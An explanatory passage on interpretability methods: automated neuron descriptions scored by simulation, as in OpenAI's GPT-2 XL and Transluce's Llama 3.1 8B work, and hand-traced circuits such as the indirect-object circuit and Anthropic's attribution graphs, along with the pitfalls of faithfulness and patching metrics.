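2. Show some of these excerpts to the explainer as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt also contains a few solved examples for other neurons. The explainer answers with a short description.
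3. Give the simulator the description and new excerpts, without the activations. For each token, the simulator assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the average weighted by these probabilities is the simulated activation.
4. Compute the correlation between simulated and real activations. This is the description's simulation score.

Accounts differ on how many excerpts were used and how many the explainer saw. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, of which the explainer saw the top five. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives 50,000 excerpts, of which it saw the top 20.

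Suppose a neuron responds to words about doing something properly, and the test excerpt is "the form was filled correctly". The simulator predicts the neuron's activations once from a good description and once from a vaguer one.

| | the | form | was | filled | correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Simulated from "doing things correctly" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
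| Simulated from "words about paperwork" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If aᵢ is the real activation at token i, sᵢ the simulated one, and ā and s̄ their averages, the simulation score is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ).

The real activations and the simulated ones in the second row both average 2. The score for the second row is 34 / √(26 × 48), or about 0.96. For the vaguer description, it is 22 / √(26 × 56), or about 0.58. The score depends on the pattern of the simulated values, not their scale, so it would still be 0.96 if the simulator had predicted 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 in the second row. The square of the score is the share of the variation in the neuron's activations that the simulated values account for after rescaling. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%, and a score of 0.15 to about 2%.

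An explanation's score depends heavily on the test text. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also computed "top-and-random" scores, using a mix of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. These scores are higher, but they give far more weight to strong activations than ordinary text would.

Correlation also leaves out whether the errors matter to the network. To check this, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions for the next token changed. They compared this with the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's average:

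ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation).

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. The two scores rose together, so the team mostly relied on correlation, which takes much less computation. But even a correlation of 0.9 corresponded to an average ablation score of only about 0.6 on top-and-random text and 0.3 on random text. A description can predict quite well when a neuron fires and still miss much of what the neuron contributes.

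### What GPT-4 found in GPT-2 XL

Most of the descriptions scored badly, with an average of 0.15 according to *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), a set of National Taiwan University lecture slides on the study. OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. According to Lee and colleagues, the 1,000 best-scoring neurons are mostly in the early layers. Many neurons in those layers respond to particular words, so a table of a neuron's average activation on each token is a natural alternative to a written description. Bills and colleagues used such tables to find neurons whose activation depends on context, such as one that responds to similes.

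Human descriptions scored 0.18 on average, only slightly better than GPT-4's, which suggests that GPT-4's writing was not the main problem. Scores were probably low both because most of these neurons have no short description and because the simulator could not make use of good ones. Bills and colleagues found that most neurons looked polysemantic, and Atkinson and Feucht report that the simulator predicted activations less well than people did.

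Some failures were clearly the explainer's, though. The Taiwanese slides show a neuron that fires after a spelling mistake, which GPT-4 described as responding to "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms". Another fires when a pattern breaks, but GPT-4 described it as responding to numbers, ordinals and possessives. Both neurons respond to how a token relates to the text before it, but GPT-4 looked for something the highlighted tokens had in common.

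Descriptions were also often too broad, partly because the explainer saw only text on which the neuron fired. One neuron fires on "not all", but GPT-4 first described it as responding to "all". Text that contained "all" without "not" would have revealed the mistake. Bills and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples, ran them through GPT-2 XL, and had GPT-4 revise the description using the real activations. This raised scores, but OpenAI still says that the vast majority of descriptions score poorly, even though, as Lee and colleagues note, the published ones had already gone through extra refinement.

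Describing directions instead of single neurons helped far more. Bills and colleagues started with a random direction in layer 10, meaning a weighted mixture of neurons, and had GPT-4 describe it. They then kept the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the weights so that the direction's real activations correlated better with them. They repeated the process with a new description each time. The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons of the same layer. This shows that layer 10 contains many directions that a short sentence describes well, and that most of them don't coincide with single neurons. But the procedure optimises the score directly, so a high score is partly guaranteed, and it doesn't show that the network uses these directions.

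Larger explainer models wrote slightly better descriptions. Descriptions of neurons in larger subject models scored much worse, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain. Training the subject model with a different activation function made its neurons easier to describe.

OpenAI acknowledged further limits. A neuron may represent a concept for which people have no word. A description covers only the text that makes a neuron fire, so two neurons that fire on full stops would get the same description even if one helped predict a capital letter and the other counted sentences. The descriptions also rest on correlations in ordinary text, so even a good one may fail on unusual text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) later audited the descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and found that even GPT-4's most confident ones were far from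 faithful.

Using the same model as explainer and simulator could also produce wording that lets the simulator predict activations but means little to a person. To check this, Bills and colleagues asked people to rank competing descriptions, and people tended to prefer the higher-scoring ones. It is harder to check whether the explainer can be trusted. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* reports that the team used a stronger model to explain a weaker one, which is a poor basis for safety audits unless one already trusts the stronger model. The team hoped that smaller, trustworthy models would eventually suffice.

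The data also contain a small error. In August 2023 OpenAI found that it had run GPT-2 with a slightly different version of the model's non-linear function, according to project notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In GPT-2 Small, a smaller model than GPT-2 XL, half of the activations were off by less than 0.01, so the error probably changed few descriptions.

### Simpler prompts

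Listing every token with its activation takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone and makes the text hard to read. Lee and colleagues tried plainer formats. The best, "Summary", shows the ordinary text and then lists the tokens that activate the neuron most strongly. It cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

This raised the average simulation score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when the weaker GPT-3.5 was the explainer. It made no clear difference with GPT-4 (0.121 and 0.124), evidently because the stronger model could handle the awkward format.

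Five members of the team also rated descriptions from 1 to 5, without knowing which prompt had produced them, for neurons that OpenAI's pipeline had explained comparatively well. GPT-4's descriptions averaged about 4.4 with either prompt, although descriptions of similarly chosen neurons had simulation scores of only about 0.23. The raters knew the field well, so inexperience can't explain the gap. An informed reader can compare a description with a display of the neuron's activations and rate it highly, even though it predicts those activations poorly.

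### How Transluce described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research laboratory Transluce kept the basic procedure but trained models specially for it. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Each neuron got two sets of descriptions, one for strongly positive activations and one for strongly negative ones, because an activation in this model's MLP blocks is the product of two numbers and can be large in either direction. The two extremes are sometimes related. For example, one neuron responds to text about America's west coast at one extreme and its east coast at the other.

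Choi and colleagues searched a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens of web text for each neuron's strongest activations. They marked the strongly activating tokens with brackets in the text, much as Lee and colleagues had done in one of their prompts. They then changed three parts of the procedure.

**Best-of-k selection.** The researchers sampled many answers from the explainer, varied the examples in the prompt to make the answers more diverse, and kept the one with the highest simulation score on new text. The test text for each neuron was 20 strongly activating excerpts and 5 random ones. For one neuron in the last layer, four of five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.28, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" and tokens with certain capital letters. The fifth, word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. Average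 scores followed a power law in the number of samples, with large gains from the first few and small ones after that. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered scores, perhaps because it made the candidates less varied.

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as a simulator, which predicts a neuron's activation at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10, given a description of the neuron. They did this because scoring 25 candidate descriptions for every neuron with a large prompted model would have been too slow. Good training data required good descriptions, which they did not yet have, so they first trained a simulator on randomly chosen candidates. They used it to pick the best candidate for each of another 2,000 neurons, then trained the final simulator on those descriptions.

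Choi and colleagues sampled 50 descriptions per neuron from GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and fine-tuned the same model on the best description for each of 2,000 neurons. The ordinary GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 samples to match the fine-tuned version's results with 50. They used the fine-tuned version to generate the published descriptions, with 25 samples for each. They then trained a Llama 3.1 8B explainer on some of these descriptions, and it scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

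The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

To compare the automatic descriptions with human ones, one of the researchers described 100 random neurons in six hours. Of the four people who had tried the task, this researcher wrote the descriptions that scored most consistently well. The researcher could see the simulation score and revise, and wrote roughly three descriptions per neuron. On new text, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

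The fine-tuned simulator had learned from machine-written descriptions, which might have biased the result. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, prompted the way Bills and colleagues had prompted GPT-4. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 against 0.34. But the automatic method had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert only three. The result shows that the whole procedure can match a careful expert on this measure, but not that a single machine-written description is better than a single human one. The same automatic descriptions scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another, so a simulation score means little unless one knows which simulator produced it.

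The machine baselines were versions of GPT-4o-mini, so the study does not show how its descriptions compare with GPT-4's. The new scores are not comparable with the 2023 average of 0.15, because the subject model, the text and the scoring all differ. The human descriptions scored 0.18 in the OpenAI study but 0.34 under Transluce's prompted simulator, so some of the apparent progress does not come from better explainers. Choi and colleagues also found that average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, rather than declining steadily with depth.

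The team reports several weaknesses in its method. The fine-tuned simulator may have learned links between descriptions and activations that a person wouldn't recognise, so a high score doesn't guarantee a clear description. Picking the best of 25 candidates slightly inflates the scores, which were 0.04 lower on average when the team checked 100 neurons on separate text. More seriously, the descriptions cover mostly a neuron's strongest activations, while some neurons that mattered to a particular answer were firing at lower levels. In an interface built on these descriptions, users found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

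### What researchers describe now

Studies that describe parts of language models now usually describe features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, mainly because so many neurons are polysemantic. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, compare 16 such studies. Ten describe sparse autoencoder features and four describe neurons, with two studies counted in both groups. Two others describe attention heads, and the remaining two describe circuits, for which people still wrote the labels.

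The 2023 procedure carried over to features with little change. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of language models, still offers OpenAI's original prompt under the name *oai_token-act-pair*, with newer models such as GPT-4o writing the explanations. It has described one feature of Google's Gemma 2B, for instance, as the beginning of a new text or document.

Attention heads need a different approach because a head has no single activation to list. One method that Feldhus and Kopf discuss multiplies a head's weight matrices with the model's vocabulary to get a table of which input tokens promote which output tokens. If "France" promotes "Paris" and "Japan" promotes "Tokyo", the head maps countries to their capitals. This method doesn't require running any text through the model, but it can identify only relations that somebody has thought to check.

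### Several descriptions per unit

Another response to polysemanticity is to write several descriptions for each neuron or feature, as PRISM does, a 2025 method that Feldhus and Kopf discuss. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides this work among several language-model agents, which first break down what activates a neuron into simple, falsifiable conditions. A clustering algorithm then groups conditions with similar meanings, and the system describes each group separately. For example, it split one neuron into a part that responds to causation and another that responds to prepositions. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, it found about five groups per neuron before a final refinement step. La Rosa and colleagues used the same idea in their clustered formulas, but grouped activations by strength rather than by meaning.

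As with longer formulas, a better fit is weak evidence by itself, because five descriptions will fit a set of excerpts better than one even if the neuron has no real division into five parts.

Some newer explainers also run their own experiments. The 2023 explainer used only the excerpts it was given, and revision was a separate step. In MAIA, a 2024 system for vision models that Atkinson and Feucht describe, GPT-4V generates or edits images, observes the unit's response and chooses the next test. If a unit fires on dogs on grass, for example, MAIA can test it on an image of the same dog on sand. For artificial units with known correct descriptions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's and slightly preferred them to human ones.

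### How researchers grade descriptions now

Although much research has moved from neurons to other units, the simulation score is still the most common automatic measure in Feldhus and Kopf's survey, used in ten of the studies they list. Their main objection is that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the description. Many newer studies give the simulator an easier task, which is to predict whether a given text would activate the unit at all. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced several scores that need less computation, some of which use this task. Other studies now base descriptions on how a unit affects the model's output instead of on what activates it.

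One can also reverse the test by having a language model write text that fits the description and measuring whether the unit fires on it. SASC, an earlier method that Atkinson and Feucht discuss, scores a description by how many standard deviations such text raises the unit's activation. On artificial units with known descriptions, it recovered the correct description in 88% of cases, and in about 67% when its developers added heavy noise or restricted the text it could search. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures overstate SASC's accuracy, because the search text came from the same dataset as the correct descriptions. Generated text can also miss relevant cases. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature with the overly broad description "stop", for which a model might write many sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop".

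Asking people is the most direct way to check whether a description makes sense to them, but it is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a study of vision models, planned a crowd-sourced test in which three raters judge 180 inputs for each neuron. It puts the cost at about $2.20 for each description of each neuron, nearly fifty times what Transluce paid to write and score its descriptions of a neuron. The expected error in the estimated correlation is still 20 to 25%, depending on whether the calculation starts from a vision-language model's guesses.

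## What does a hand-traced circuit show, and how can it mislead?

Even a description that accurately predicts a neuron's activations doesn't explain how earlier layers produce them or what later layers do with them. Circuit tracing tries to explain both. In a convolutional network, researchers can read much of the explanation from the weights. Transformers are harder to trace because attention moves information between tokens differently on each prompt, so researchers rely more on experiments.

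### Reading the weights of a vision model

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues found that most of the neurons' input comes from simpler curve and line detectors earlier in the network.

The connection between an early curve detector and a later one is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When both prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve across the grid, with small negative or zero weights around it. Suppose, to simplify, that the five positions along the curve have a weight of +1 and the other twenty have −0.5. If the early detector fires at all five positions on the curve, the later one receives 5. If it fires at five positions along a straight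 line that crosses the curve twice, the later one receives only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The later detector therefore responds when short curved pieces line up into a longer curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve, and the whole pattern rotates from one curve detector to the next. (The grids ignore one ReLU in the middle of the calculation, so they simplify slightly.)

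Olah and colleagues also collected evidence that doesn't depend on the weights. Images they optimised to excite a curve detector contained curves, and artificial curves excited it only near the expected orientation. When they rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. Rare inputs might still excite the detectors for some other reason, and the circuit has many small weights whose role nobody has worked out.

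The car circuit, which detects windows above wheels, was traced by reading weights in the same way. Weights are much less informative in the next layer, where the car signal spreads across neurons that detect dogs, because a single weight may matter for dogs, for cars or for both.

A third circuit shows most clearly what a label leaves out. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to dog heads facing in any direction, and "dog head" is a good label for them. Olah and colleagues found that the network builds these neurons from two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other over several layers before they join. The neurons would have the same label if the network instead checked for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

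### A circuit that picks the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm can produce this answer by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

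Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour by the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of "Mary" minus that of "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of cases.

To find the parts responsible, they used activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt, replacing some of its activations with those from a run on another prompt, and measuring how the output changes. Here the second prompt had the same wording but three unrelated names, as in "When Paul and Anna went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes the clue about which name to repeat. If patching a head lowers the logit difference, the head was carrying some of that clue.

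Patching a head's whole output affects everything later in the model. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which changes only the head's effect along chosen paths, such as the direct path to the model's output. This let them work backwards from the answer.

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. The better the match, the more of that earlier token's value the head copies to the current position. Patching can target the query, the key or the value.

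1. They patched each head's direct path to the output. Three heads in the late layers raised the logit difference most. These *name mover heads* pay most attention to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. In a separate test of copying, the input name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
2. They patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. Four heads mattered, which they called *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for the subject, John. When they patched these heads, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary".
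3. They patched the paths to the S-inhibition heads' values. This led to heads that are active at the second "John" and register that the name has occurred before. *Duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John". *Induction heads* attend to the word after it, with the help of *previous token heads*, which copy information about each token to the next position.

The names of the heads are easy to misread. The S-inhibition heads change which tokens the name mover heads attend to, but a GPT-5 summary of the circuit, reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), describes them as suppressing the subject's logit. The S-inhibition heads affect attention mainly by passing on the *position* of the first "John", and to a lesser extent the name itself. Wang and colleagues showed this by patching the duplicate token and induction heads. Changing the position signal had at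 least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name and keeping the position had less than 8%.

Other heads did not fit the simple algorithm. Two *negative name mover heads* make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these *backup name mover heads* to the circuit, which brought it to 26 heads in seven groups.

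If the model relies on detecting duplicates, as this account claims, then a second mention of the right name should lead to more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra mention was of John, the figure fell to 0.4%. This is good evidence for duplicate detection, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of such passages without knowing the circuit.

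The circuit contains only attention heads. Ablating all the MLP blocks after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, so the heads depend on processing outside the circuit. Even so, the circuit remains a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because other researchers had already studied the circuit.

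### Faithfulness and completeness

Let F(X) be the average logit difference when the parts in X work normally and the experimenter ablates everything else. If M is the whole model and C the circuit, then

faithfulness = F(C) / F(M).

Wang and colleagues ablated each activation by replacing it with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit alone scored 3.10 and the full model 3.56, so faithfulness was 87%.

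A faithful circuit may still leave out parts that do the same work. The test for completeness is to remove the same set of parts, K, from both the circuit and the model, and compare what remains:

incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |.

This should be small for every K. If K is the whole circuit, the test measures how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit is removed.

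Suppose a model has two separate pathways, A and B, either of which alone is enough to produce a logit difference of 4. If both are removed, the difference is 0.

| Proposed circuit | Only the circuit kept | Only the circuit removed | Incompleteness with the whole circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (100% faithful) | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 4 (100% faithful) | 0 | 0 |

The two proposals differ in completeness but not in faithfulness. Similarly, in GPT-2, a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the final circuit did. But the simpler circuit failed the completeness test on randomly chosen sets of heads, while the final circuit passed it.

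Testing every K is impossible in practice, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues also used a greedy search, which built K one part at a time to maximise the mismatch. It found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's whole logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common. The circuit therefore describes the model's normal behaviour well, but it does not predict well what happens when some combinations of heads are disabled.

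### From Dallas to Austin

An attention head can do many unrelated jobs, so researchers at Anthropic built circuits from learned features instead of heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised the answer.

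The first step is to build a *replacement model*, which replaces the MLP neurons with learned features. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, where each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The one for Haiku had 30 million features. Replacement models are imperfect copies. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest cases.

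For a single prompt, the researchers can make the copy's output match the original's exactly. They add *error nodes*, which contain whatever the features fail to reproduce, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected copy may still produce that output through different computations.

With attention fixed, one feature's effect on a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a constant. The same is true of ordinary transcoders, but here the constant holds only for that prompt. Each of these effects is an edge in the attribution graph, and a feature's input is the sum of the edges that lead to it.

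Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the answer. The default setting removes about nine in ten nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. In one example, a 236-node graph accounted for 87% of the inputs to its important nodes, a 55-node graph for 70%, and a 27-node graph for 58%.

People then label the remaining features and group them into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also tried clustering features automatically, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. Grouping matters because features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active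 on all of them.

In the Dallas graph, the "Dallas" supernode promotes "Texas", while "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". The graph also connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues steered the original model after fixing their labels and groups. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

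The swap is the strongest result, because the graph led them to predict one specific new answer. Some of the other effects are weaker evidence than they seem. The steering method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. The experiments are also coarse, since Ameisen and colleagues usually steered whole supernodes and reported the layer at which steering had the largest effect.

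### What the graphs cost and what they miss

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that working out a circuit by hand takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues are slightly more optimistic, saying that with practice the key mechanisms can become visible in under ten minutes and the overall picture in one to two hours, though validation can take longer and newcomers may need more time. In a first experiment described in *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, the author printed out activations and annotated them by hand over several days.

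Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the graphs for those prompts capture only a small part of what the model does. If an unsuccessful graph takes as long as a successful one, each useful result takes about four times the quoted hours. Computing the graphs is now much easier than understanding them. When Anthropic released the tools publicly in May 2025, it included graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed and invited others to study them. Neuronpedia has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

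The most serious limit of attribution graphs is that they don't explain attention. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. For the same reason, a graph of the sentence about Mary and John would omit how the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers.

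Error nodes are another gap, because they affect other nodes but nobody can interpret them or trace their causes. In the graph for one disguised malware request, almost all the nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not find out why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and the names of well-known people suppress them. When Haiku wrongly answers a question about someone obscure, it may be because those features were inactive, but the graph would not show them.

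Finally, the replacement model may produce the same output as the original model through different computations. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing features in both models and comparing the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical direction. The differences grew considerably over more layers, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of links.

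### Wrong labels inside circuits

Researchers name the nodes of an attribution graph mainly by reading text on which each feature fires, starting with the strongest examples. They also consider which tokens a feature promotes and what it connects to. A hand-traced circuit can therefore contain the same labelling errors as an automatic description.

Ameisen and colleagues had a rare chance to check their labels for addition features, because they could run every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature fired. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The wrong label implies that the feature should also fire on 32 + 43, and it makes an intermediate step in the circuit look like a result.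 Ameisen and colleagues expect such errors to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many varieties of refusal.

Grouping features into supernodes can also hide misleading labels. In a graph for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the researchers deliberately put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group although it fires more strongly on the word "synergy". Only its response to Jordan matters on that prompt, but the label would mislead anyone who applied it to other text. Steering changes all the features in a group together, so it is unlikely to expose one that is mislabelled.

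An attention head's name can also be correct without describing its role in a particular circuit. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences by helping to predict "B" after "A B … A". In the indirect object circuit, they instead supply the position of the first "John".

### How much does the score depend on the test?

The 87% figure for the indirect object circuit depends on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Researchers can ablate whole heads or single connections, at every token or only at some, and replace activations with zero, an average or values from another prompt.

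Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions it specifies. The median faithfulness rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The scores were lower when they ablated at every token position, and also when they ablated using values from other prompts instead of averages.

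A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives a faithfulness of 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives lower scores on their data.

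Miller and colleagues answer their own objection by arguing that the right ablation depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, because it removes that information too. Mean ablation is better if the question is only which name the model picks, because it preserves everything the sentences have in common.

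Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. In one transformer, a connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting it to zero breaks the program, but patching in its value from another input changes nothing. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit but searched for circuits by patching, so their search algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuits and to search for them, all three algorithms they tested recovered the circuits perfectly.

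This addresses the worry about different methods, but they also found that the indirect object circuit's faithfulness varied widely between prompts even with one fixed method. A few extreme scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. Some of this variation must come from dividing by logit differences close to zero, but the circuit also doesn't match the model closely on many ordinary prompts, which the average of 87% doesn't show.

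### Can several circuits explain the same behaviour?

Researchers usually write as if a behaviour had one correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In this network they found 85 circuits, each of which computed XOR perfectly on its own. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

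Starting from an algorithm didn't identify a single explanation. In this approach, a researcher proposes an algorithm, matches its intermediate values to groups of neurons, and changes both together to see whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and they could be matched to the network in 159 ways. Increasing the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

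One reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change one behaviour, but not for someone who wants to know which steps the network takes. Another reply is to use stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues counted a circuit as perfect if it gave the right answers on its own, which tests faithfulness. A completeness test would reject any circuit that leaves another working circuit in the rest of the network, and would probably shorten the list of candidates considerably. It wouldn't settle which logic gates the neurons in the remaining circuits represent. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

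The networks are also very small, and training them on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. Large language models have to do far more with their neurons, so they may allow fewer explanations for each behaviour. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but say that someone needs to show it. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

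### Patching can open an unused pathway

Researchers often patch a direction instead of a single neuron, and conclude that it carries a concept if the output changes as expected. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong, because the patch may work by activating a dormant pathway that the model doesn't use on normal inputs.

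A simple example with two neurons in one layer shows how a hand-traced circuit can mislead. The first neuron is 1 for prompts about Mary and −1 for prompts about John, but no later layer uses its output. Later layers do use the second neuron's output, but it is 0 on every prompt, so neither neuron explains how the model tells the names apart.

A researcher now patches the direction halfway between the two neurons, in which both change by equal amounts. The activations are (1, 0) on a Mary prompt and (−1, 0) on a John prompt. Replacing the Mary prompt's component along this direction with the John prompt's gives (0, −1). The second neuron is now at −1, a value it never normally has, and the output may switch to John. This effect arises because the direction combines information that the model does not use with a pathway that is normally inactive, but it makes the direction look as if it carries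 the name.

Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching a direction needs further evidence that the model normally uses that direction, not that the method is useless. In the example, ablating each neuron separately would reveal the problem, because neither ablation would change the answer on a normal prompt.

Wu and colleagues (2024) defended their method of searching for such directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in that defence was that the method's explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. This is a fair defence of the method as a tool for control, but a weaker defence of a circuit, which is a claim about the pathways the model uses when nobody is interfering with it.

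The same concern applies to steering in the Dallas example. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited features by setting them to negative values, which the features never have on a real prompt. Swapping in countries or other places that aren't US states sometimes required stronger steering, and they suggest this may be because those features fit less naturally into the circuit. The swap to "Sacramento" shows that the state features *can* determine the answer, but the evidence that they normally do comes from the graph, which the researchers computed from the model's activity on the unaltered prompt.

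## How much of a network does each approach cover?

OpenAI described every neuron in GPT-2 XL, but described well under 1% of them well. Both figures measure coverage. Coverage is a fraction, and researchers divide by at least five different totals:

- the units in a layer or network, to find the share that have a label
- the concepts on a list, to find the share that match some unit
- the range of a unit's activations, to find how much of it the label fits
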